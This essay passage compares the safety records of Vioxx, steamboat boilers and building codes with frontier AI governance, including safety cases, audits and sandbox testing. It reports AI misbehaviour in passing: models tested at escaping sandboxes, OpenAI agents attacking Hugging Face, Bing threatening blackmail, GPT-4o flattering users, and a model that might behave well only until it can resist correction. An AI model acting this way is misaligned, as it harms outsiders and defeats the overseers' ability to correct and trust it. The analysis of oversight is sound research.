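Randomisation had made the two groups comparable, but without a placebo group the trial could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. Biochemistry was compatible with both explanations, but the size of the difference in heart attacks between the groups made the naproxen explanation less plausible. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, whereas aspirin had prevented 44 per cent in a large trial of American doctors.

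The FDA received the results in June 2000 and prepared two reports on possible heart risks in February 2001. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* criticises the agency for requiring only label changes, although scientists were asking for further trials. A warning went onto the label in April 2002. In September 2004 another Merck trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib than on placebo after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug that month, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

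Estimates of the damage vary widely. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks in the United States, while Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. The larger figure is the drug's 80 million users multiplied by the excess risk in APPROVe, 16 per 1,000, which assumes that each of them took the drug for as long as the trial's patients. It is probably much too high, because in Moslemzadeh and colleagues' data the risk was clearly higher only after more than three months of continuous use.

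Rofecoxib's risk to the heart and circulation could have been detected sooner from routine medical records. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched British general practice records from 1999 to 2004 and found 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. By comparing them with similar users who had none of these events, they could detect the danger three years after launch. A second method gave a signal after two years. It compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use several months earlier, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people.

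The two-year result may be too favourable. Use of rofecoxib was growing after its launch, so a patient was more likely to be taking it in a later period than an earlier one even if it did no harm. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for. In 2001 an analyst would have been watching hundreds of drugs for many kinds of harm and sorting through false alarms. Still, the records existed, and a warning in 2001 would have come three years before the drug was withdrawn.

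Hospital statistics also contained a sign of rofecoxib's harm. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that stays for heart attacks at two Boston hospitals rose by 18.5 per cent while the drug was on sale. These stays closely followed national prescriptions of rofecoxib and a related drug, whereas stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not. But hospitals also adopted a more sensitive blood test for heart attacks around 2000, which could explain part of the rise.

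People still disagree about Merck's conduct. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* accuses the company of leaving heart attacks and deaths out of trial reports. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (2006), Merck's Heinley called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false". The physician Richard Kravitz set that question aside and argued in *Author's Reply* (2006) that a two-year ban on advertising new drugs to the public would have let evidence accumulate before so many people took Vioxx.

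### A randomised trial of help from AI

Researchers can also use randomised trials to study what AI does to its users. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and versions of the leading Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

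The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

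So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. The confidence interval on the main measure runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but at the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not greatly help novices finish complex procedures, and warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

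Unlike tests of the models alone, the trial showed that novices often failed to get usable answers from models that were outperforming experts on written biology questions. The models also frequently proposed wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks. A developer who judged the danger from written tests alone might have overestimated it.

A drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial and for decades afterwards. But participants in Hong and colleagues' study received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during its last weeks, so the treatment changed partway through. By the time the results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, the developers had released newer models. Control groups will also be harder to find. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to some AI use, and a future trial may struggle to recruit novices who can do without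 it.

AI companies have one advantage over drug companies. They can randomly assign millions of users to two versions of a model and have results within days. The hard part is choosing what to measure. Before OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, it tested the new version on a small share of users, who liked it. Their approval was a surrogate, a quick and convenient measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. The suppression of irregular heartbeats was also a surrogate, and in both cases the surrogate improved while the drug or the update was doing harm.

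### Approving changes in advance

When a product changes faster than regulators can test it, regulators can approve a procedure for changing it. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) describes a similar idea for medicines. Under the European Medicines Agency's "adaptive pathways", a drug goes first to a limited group of patients, and the licence widens or narrows as results come in. Kenneth Oye of MIT, whose talk the report summarises, cited thalidomide and Vioxx as cases where earlier systems failed to adapt. He said adaptation is hard to arrange because companies want predictable rules and regulators fear that revising a standard will make it look arbitrary.

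The FDA has a version of this, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical devices that contain AI. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance in December 2024. In its application, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device stays within its intended use.

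For example, the plan for a program that marks possible strokes on brain scans might let the company retrain the program on images from another make of scanner and release the new version if it finds at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a set of scans with known diagnoses. This works because the task is narrow and doctors can establish the right answer. The company must still limit how often it reuses the same scans. If it tries twenty versions and releases the one that passes, that version may have passed partly by luck, as can happen when a trial committee looks at its results too often.

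A developer of a general-purpose model could not write such a plan for the whole model. The plan would have to list the intended uses and the correct behaviour for each, and retraining the model for one purpose can change its behaviour in many others. A company that builds a narrow product on the model could write one, provided the developer tells the company about updates or lets it keep the old version.

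### Reports of AI incidents

Monitoring of AI in use is much less developed than pharmacovigilance. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, relies largely on news stories, so it overrepresents harms that interest journalists. It does not record how often people used each system without trouble. An increase in entries may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that reporters are paying more attention.

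Some AI developers are now legally required to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. These requirements suit distinct events with an obvious connection to AI, such as a stolen model or an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. Harm like that caused by rofecoxib, which slightly raised the rate of heart attacks when many people already had them, would probably go unreported.

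Finding that kind of harm would require data on what happened to users and to similar non-users, but neither law sets up a system to collect it. California is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027.

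## Boiler codes and building codes

A boiler explosion is obvious, whereas finding that a drug slightly raises the rate of heart attacks takes careful comparisons. Americans had this clear evidence of failure from 1816, when a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Washington*, but boilers kept killing people in large numbers for about a century. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) reports 233 steamboat explosions and 2,562 deaths between 1816 and 1848. Fast feedback was not enough because owners did not know how to prevent explosions and had little reason to apply what others found out.

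### Steamboats before and after inspection

Congress first considered boiler explosions in 1824, after one on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour. Some members wanted to ban high-pressure engines, but they had almost no information about boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and the proposal died. Six years later the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60. This time the government paid for research by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. The experiments included blowing up boilers in a quarry (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*).

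The Institute's team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, so a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, could not prevent every explosion. In the experiments, adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, contrary to the theory that explosions happened when cold water entered and flashed into steam.

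These results reached few people on the rivers, because the Institute printed only 500 copies of its report. The Commissioner of Patents republished long extracts in 1849, in an edition of 10,000 copies. Boat engineers had meanwhile learned from experience that explosions tended to follow low water, though they could not explain why. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Crews kept the fires burning during a stop, but the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped with the boat. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. In the years before 1852, many owners fitted a "doctor pump", which kept feeding the boilers while the boat stood still.

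Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Inspectors had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria. Their only pay for this work was a $5 fee from the owner, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service that the government paid for. Inspectors now had to fill each boiler with water once a year and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The law also required a locked safety valve, iron plates stamped with their quality, and licences for engineers and pilots.

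The data that Langlois and colleagues collected for the western rivers give these rates:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 38 | 196 |
| 1830 | 101 | 1,151 |
| 1831–1838 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the 1838 law once they allowed for the improvement already under way, even though the table makes both laws look effective. The 1852 law did reduce explosions. Their model implies that there would have been about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, but there were 47. The explosion rate in those years was about one-seventeenth of the rate in the late 1820s. On these figures, gradual improvement reduced the rate by a factor of about six, and the 1852 law reduced it by a further factor of nearly three.

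That division is rough because it comes from the first draft of a working paper with only eight years of data after the law, and because doctor pumps and better water gauges were spreading at about the same time. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. They do not test this statistically, and few boat engineers could have read the research before 1849. The gradual improvement seems to have come more from craft. Mechanics machined shafts more accurately, replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, and fitted gauges made from a new glass that steam did not cloud.

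Explosions became rarer but deadlier. The average explosion killed about five people in the late 1820s and about twelve in the 1850s, when boats were larger and carried more passengers.

### Insurers and engineers

The 1852 inspections did not protect factory workers or end disasters on the rivers. In April 1865 three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,500 people died, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The next year businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. An insurer that pays for explosions has a reason to find out what causes them, and it can refuse to cover an owner who ignores its advice. American boilermakers adopted Hartford's standards in the late 1880s, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

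British insurers did similar work. In 1872 the chief engineer of an insurance company published short accounts of 1,046 boiler explosions (Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*). Two years earlier, a witness had told a parliamentary committee that factory boilers were not inspected at all, though barely trained labourers often ran them (quoted in Bartrip, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*).

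Boilers kept exploding in the United States despite insurance. ASME counts 159 explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the following decade. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890 and fewer before that, so on average at least 1 in 500 exploded each year. Typical operating pressures also rose, from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890.

On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a manager of the Hartford company, who saw no carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". Massachusetts set up a board, which wrote three pages of rules, and in 1907 passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers.

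Other states wrote their own rules, and ASME set out to produce one code for all of them. Some boilermakers opposed limits on pressure, and one accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition, dated 1914, appeared in 1915 and had 114 small pages. By 2001, according to ASME's history of the code, it had more than 16,000 larger pages and over 800 volunteers working on it. The society cannot force anyone to obey the code, but 49 of the 50 states have written parts of it into law. In 1919 state inspectors formed the National Board to enforce it, aiming for "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

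In the ten years to 2001, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels in North America killed 127 people, just under 13 a year (ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*). The Grover boiler explosion alone had killed more than four times that yearly number. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* credits the improvement to an understanding of how boilers explode and to government-enforced standards. Better metal alone was probably not enough. Makers had replaced wrought iron with steel before 1900, when explosions were still common, and higher pressures offset some of the added strength.

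### How engineers put experience into a code

A safety factor is the load a part can bear divided by the load it is supposed to carry. Suppose that a part must carry 10 tonnes and an engineer builds it to bear 40, a safety factor of four. The load then turns out to be 15 tonnes, the material is 30 per cent weaker than its maker claimed, and the engineer's theory had overestimated the part's strength by a quarter. The real strength is

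40 × 0.7 / 1.25 = 22.4 tonnes

and the part holds. With a factor of two the real strength would have been 11.2 tonnes, and it would have broken. The engineer does not need to know which of his figures are wrong, only that the errors together are unlikely to exceed a factor of four.

The same calculation works for the steamboats. Steam at pressure *p* stretches the wall of a cylinder of radius *r* and thickness *t* with a stress of

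σ = *pr*/*t*

A typical western boiler was 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At the legal pressure limit of 110 psi, the stress in the walls was 110 × 21 / 0.25 = 9,240 psi. If the iron broke at 50,000 psi and the rivet holes reduced the seam to 60 per cent of that strength, the safety factor was about 3.2.

A code can set a safety factor for everyone and change it as knowledge improves. ASME's committee began with a factor of 5 for boilers, then lowered it to 4 around the middle of the twentieth century and to 3.5 in 1999, as steel, welding and inspection got better.

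A proof test checks the individual boiler. In the 1852 test the stress rose to 13,860 psi, so the seam in this example would fail if it had lost more than about 54 per cent of its strength, whether from rust, bad iron or poor riveting. The inspector did not have to identify the defect beforehand. Using cold water also made the test fairly safe, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam, so a weak boiler would usually just leak or split. But a seam that had lost half its strength would pass, and it might weaken further before the next year's test.

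Lists of permitted materials let a designer benefit from failures he has never heard of. If certain plates have cracked in service, a code committee can exclude them before anyone explains why. Kroll and colleagues mention an aviation saying, "checklists are written in blood", meaning that it often takes a disaster to get a precaution adopted. For example, engineers came to blame the Grover explosion on a crack hidden in the seam where two plates overlapped, and the 1914 code required larger boilers to have plates that met edge to edge under covering straps.

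### What earthquakes showed about margins

A safety factor protects only against the kind of failure the engineer calculated. The boiler formula covers steady stretching, so a large margin may be little help if the metal cracks a bit further each time it heats and cools. Similarly, extra strength to bear the weight of traffic would not have steadied a bridge deck that twisted in the wind.

Building codes have the same limitation with earthquakes. Designing an ordinary building to stay rigid in a violent earthquake would cost too much, so engineers rely on the frame to absorb energy by bending a long way before it breaks. In 1971 an earthquake wrecked the almost new Olive View Hospital in Los Angeles. Many of its concrete columns shattered because their steel ties were spaced too widely to hold the concrete together once it cracked. Others, wrapped in a closely spaced steel spiral, leaned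 badly but kept carrying the floors. Later codes required closely spaced steel.

Before the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, engineers were particularly confident in welded steel frames because steel can bend a long way without breaking. After the earthquake, inspectors found cracked welds where beams met columns in more than a hundred buildings with these frames. The welds had broken before the steel could bend. None of these buildings collapsed, but officials withdrew the standard connection from the code that year, and researchers tested replacements on full-sized joints.

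Each revision of the building code addressed a kind of failure that engineers had missed. They could learn this way because the city could rebuild after each earthquake.

### Leveson's comparison with software

In 1992 the engineer Nancy Leveson compared software with the high-pressure steam engine. According to *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025), she made the comparison in a keynote speech at a software engineering conference, where she cited ASME's boiler codes and raised the prospect of "Exploding Software".

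In the later article, *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Leveson (1994) noted that computers had so far caused few accidents, and credited this to engineers' restraint in letting them control dangerous equipment. She expected that restraint to weaken as the economic benefits became clear, and wanted companies to introduce computers no faster than they could do so safely. In her account, boiler technology had lagged behind steam engine technology, and safety devices disappointed their inventors because nobody understood why boilers exploded.

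The steamboat data only partly support her argument. False theories of why boilers exploded did mislead people, but yearly pressure tests worked even though the inspectors had no theory. Her comparison of boilers with software is also weak in a way that studying boilers could not have resolved. Pressure is a single quantity that pushes every boiler towards the same kind of failure, so a test at 165 psi is good evidence that a boiler will hold at 110 psi. Program inputs have no similar scale, and nobody knows what it would mean to build a program four times as strong as it needs to be.

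### Company frameworks and safety cases

The closest thing to a building code for frontier AI is the safety framework, in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires if a model has them. The developer writes the standard, and its own people usually decide whether a model meets it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes how three developers handle these decisions. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind to internal safety councils, and OpenAI to a Safety Advisory Group that reports to its leaders and to a board committee.

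OpenAI has since proposed safety cases for training as well as release. Lee and colleagues explain that a safety case uses an explicit argument to link evidence to a claim, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain attack. Aircraft engineers break the main claim into claims about components whose intended behaviour they specified in advance, but AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They often argue instead that the model is no worse than an existing person or program, though nobody may ever have certified that person or program as safe.

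OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing summarises the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

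The dissenting report guards well against one-sided arguments, and the automatic pause gives OpenAI a rule that an auditor could check. But the reviewers work for the company that wants the model. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors should also have enough access to verify the case. This would reduce the problem if they were free to publish an unfavourable finding.

Older industries have had trouble with safety cases too. In MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. After Britain lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context of use, but a general-purpose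 model has no single context.

### Laws, audits and the White House accord

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue one that does not. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both this law and the European Union's AI Act. Illinois has gone further with a law on audits. An outside audit can show that a company did what it promised, which the public could not otherwise know. But if the auditors can compare the company's conduct only with its own framework, they are in much the same position as the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who had to carry out inspections without any criteria.

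The European Commission has more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, order changes and impose fines. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply, but it lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

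The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than a boiler or building code. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the agreement. The accord specifies who does the checking but sets no technical standard for them to apply.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Manufacturers helped write the boiler code too, so the companies' involvement does not make the new body worthless. But ASME also put users and others on its committees, and the states gave the code legal force and sent their own inspectors.

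### Whether AI has a safety factor

The European code of practice requires companies that sign it to leave a "safety margin" when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak tests, safeguards that people may get around, and abilities that improve after the assessment. The code doesn't set a numerical margin, which would be hard to do without a scale for the danger.

OpenAI has something like a proof test for its sandboxes, the closed computer systems in which it trains models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes setting teams of its strongest models to try to break out, reach the internet or contact agents that should be beyond their reach. Steamboat inspectors tested boilers at one and a half times the working pressure, but OpenAI can't test its sandboxes with a similar margin because it has no models more capable than its strongest ones. It could create some margin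 by giving the attacking models extra help, such as the sandbox's plans or advice from human experts. Even then, a safe result might soon be out of date. If the relevant ability doubled every four months, a fourfold margin would last eight months, whereas boiler pressures took forty years to rise by a factor of less than three.

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed limits that resemble the cap of 110 psi. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to share limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to be able to raise those limits as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its model crossed a limit. The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and leaves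 open who would enforce them.

An inspector could read a boiler's pressure from a gauge, and the stress in the iron rose in proportion to that pressure. OpenAI, by contrast, calculates its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. To set a limit with a margin below the point of failure, a committee would need to know how much more dangerous a model becomes when its perplexity falls by a given amount, and nobody has shown this.

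## Whether the precedents carry over to frontier AI

AI developers cannot yet measure how far a model is from a dangerous failure. Nobody could measure that for aspirin in 1900 either, and people used it safely for decades. Anyone who draws comfort from this must show that AI resembles aspirin in whatever kept aspirin safe. The case against the comparison has four steps:

1. Some technologies without an explanatory theory stayed safe while the six conditions held.
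2. They stayed safe because of those conditions.
3. Where a condition failed and nothing replaced it, people came to harm.
4. Frontier AI systems, as companies now deploy them, lack several of the conditions.

If these claims are true, the safety record of earlier technologies is not a reason for confidence in frontier AI. AI could still turn out to be safe, because developers may find substitutes for the missing conditions or the failures that people fear may never happen.

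### How well the history supports the argument

Aspirin and stone arches show that some technologies stayed safe without a theory, but it is harder to show that the six conditions were the reason. Six conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 64 ways, and there are only about twenty technologies, from aspirin to boilers, to compare. The conditions also tend to occur together. A pill harms one patient at a time, and that patient can stop taking it, so the history of pills cannot show whether small failures or reversibility mattered more. Many safe technologies also had inspectors, insurers or owners who lost money when something broke.

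Pairs of cases that differ in one main respect are better evidence. Thalidomide and DES both caused rare and striking injuries, but doctors took far longer to trace those from DES, mainly because they appeared so much later. Clean and contaminated heparin are a similar pair for the condition that units be stable. Such pairs show that a condition can matter, but not that the list of conditions is complete. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, met every condition as used in kitchen refrigerators and still damaged the ozone layer.

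Nuclear power and aviation seem to contradict the claim that harm follows when a condition fails, because a single failure in either can kill many people, yet both have good records. Parson attributes those records to strong control, which would mean that control replaced the missing condition. But whenever a technology lacks a condition and does no harm, a defender of the claim can search its history until he finds a precaution to credit. To test the claim fairly, people would have to say in advance what counts as a replacement. For an AI agent, it might be a sandbox that the strongest available attackers have failed to break, or a monitor that stops an action before it takes effect.

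The conclusion does not depend much on this claim. Even if technologies often do no harm when a condition is missing, a safety record from one set of conditions is still weak evidence of safety under another.

### Four deployments

Whether AI meets the conditions depends on how people deploy it, so the table rates four deployments. The medical classifier looks for one disease, and its maker keeps its parameters fixed. The chat assistant and the agent run on a frontier model that its developer hosts, and the open-weight release is a model that is nearly as capable. The ratings apply the standard that aspirin meets, so a technology can count as reversible if people can easily stop using it, even though past injuries can't be undone.

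| Condition | Fixed medical classifier | Hosted chat assistant | Agent with internet access | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use within tested limits | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Stable and repeatable units | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Fast and visible feedback | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Reversibility | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
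| Individually small failures | Met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| Objects that do not adapt | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |

The classifier stays within tested limits only if its maker tested it as hospitals will use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that was not tested this way. Epic, which supplies record systems to hospitals, built it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in the tests it could use a diagnosis it was supposed to supply. Feedback on such a tool is also uneven, because doctors see every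 false alert but may blame the illness when the tool misses a case.

The same model can have small failures in a chat window and large ones as an agent. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Seth Lazar, a professor at the Australian National University, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. According to Fortune (2026), most people were not too worried because they knew it could not do so, whereas an agent can do anything a person can do on a computer. The condition that failures are small is still only "partly met" for the chat assistant, because one fault can reach all its users at once.

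An open-weight model is arguably the most stable of the four, since its developer cannot alter a copy that a hospital keeps on its own machines. But other users retrain their copies or remove the safeguards, so experience with one copy may be a poor guide to the next. The harm a copy can do depends on the model's abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), from the same institute, puts open-weight models only months behind the most capable closed ones. If that is right, anyone may soon be able to run a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra, and the rating for small failures would drop to "not met".

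The maker of the classifier can reasonably appeal to precedent, because the product resembles a drug or an appliance in most relevant ways. It is not a frontier AI system, but a company could build something similar by restricting one fixed version of a frontier model to a narrow task. General assistants and agents lack several of the conditions under which earlier technologies stayed safe, but developers can meet most of them in particular products by giving up most of what the model can do.

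### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects, as electricity did, but think people can control it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A new AI method changes little until companies build products with it and customers reorganise their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines.

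Companies also want proof that a system is reliable before they trust it with anything important. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in driverless cars. Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber sold its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. If companies adopt AI in this way, ordinary business will provide tested limits and feedback.

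Kapoor and Narayanan concede that some products will spread more the way social media did. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done. They also accept that criminals can start using AI before it is widely adopted. They propose resilience, meaning defences that work wherever an attack comes from. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match, and defenders have used these programs to repair their own systems. However, they acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while when computer worms first appeared, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

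*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is like past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. A claim in the guide that Narayanan and Kapoor published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 faces a more direct difficulty. They wrote that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them. One could call internal testing a form of deployment, but then slow adoption by customers would not protect against its risks.

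Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate them. This is a reasonable objection to confident predictions of disaster, but it applies equally to inferring from the safety record of drugs or bridges that the risk from AI is low.

### Learning from deployment

OpenAI has long argued that people learn about AI risks by releasing models. In 2022, two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers, it reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. The company calls its policy "iterative deployment" and explains it in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, so it at first held back GPT-2, a 2019 model that was weak by today's standards. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems,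 and expects to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

This is Wildavsky's case for trial and error, and it has the same limits. Each failure must be small enough to survive, and the next model must resemble the last closely enough for the lessons to apply. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". It also makes exceptions where the risk would be unacceptable, and might then release a model only to trusted users or release something the model developed instead of the model itself.

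In July 2026 OpenAI described a more cautious practice in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. It had given a new model to a limited group of its staff, paused access when the model misbehaved, and turned the failures into new tests. It then added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this replay.

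This practice meets more of the conditions than an immediate public release does, since fewer people are exposed and the company can stop the trial quickly. Tests built from past failures are still a poor guide to new kinds of failure, and limited access protects outsiders only if the model stays inside its sandbox. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the week before the company published its account. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classes the attack as what Perrow called a normal accident. By September, OpenAI was proposing safety documents for training runs as well as releases, which treats a model as a possible hazard before it is deployed.

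### The attempt that has to succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that trial and error will fail for AI far more capable than people. Developers can learn from the mistakes of weak systems, but a system that capable might kill everyone the first time it went wrong, so methods that had worked on weak systems would have to work on it at the first attempt. According to a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, gradual progress does not remove this difficulty, because developers must at some point pass from failures they can observe to one that "kills the observer".

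The LessWrong post *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this with space probes. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) In 1992 NASA launched the Mars Observer, which cost 813 million dollars. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the voyage and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could use what they learned on later missions, but nobody could reach the probe to replace the valve.

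*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the book's website, describes a dangerous first attempt that succeeded. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. The reaction grows when the multiplication factor, the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the last, is above 100 per cent. Just above that point, growth depends on a small share of neutrons that appear seconds late, so operators have time to respond. At about 100.65 per cent the reaction can grow without the late neutrons and runs out of control almost at once. Fermi went no higher than 100.06 per cent. His team had worked out these rules beforehand, so they did not have to discover the runaway threshold by crossing it.

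Fermi's reactor is a good argument for having a theory before approaching a threshold where mistakes can do serious harm, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question.

A reader replying to the post about space probes quotes a different objection from the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks Yudkowsky confuses the claim that developers must succeed at the first critical attempt with the claim that they can learn nothing useful before it. Christiano expects developers to learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems. Astronauts landed on the Moon at the first attempt after earlier crews had rehearsed almost everything except the landing, though NASA also had an excellent theory of how spacecraft move.

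Nobody knows how much rehearsal AI developers will get. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Problem*, guesses that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. The estimate depends on those systems failing for the same reasons as stronger ones, which would not be true of a model that behaved well only until it could resist correction.

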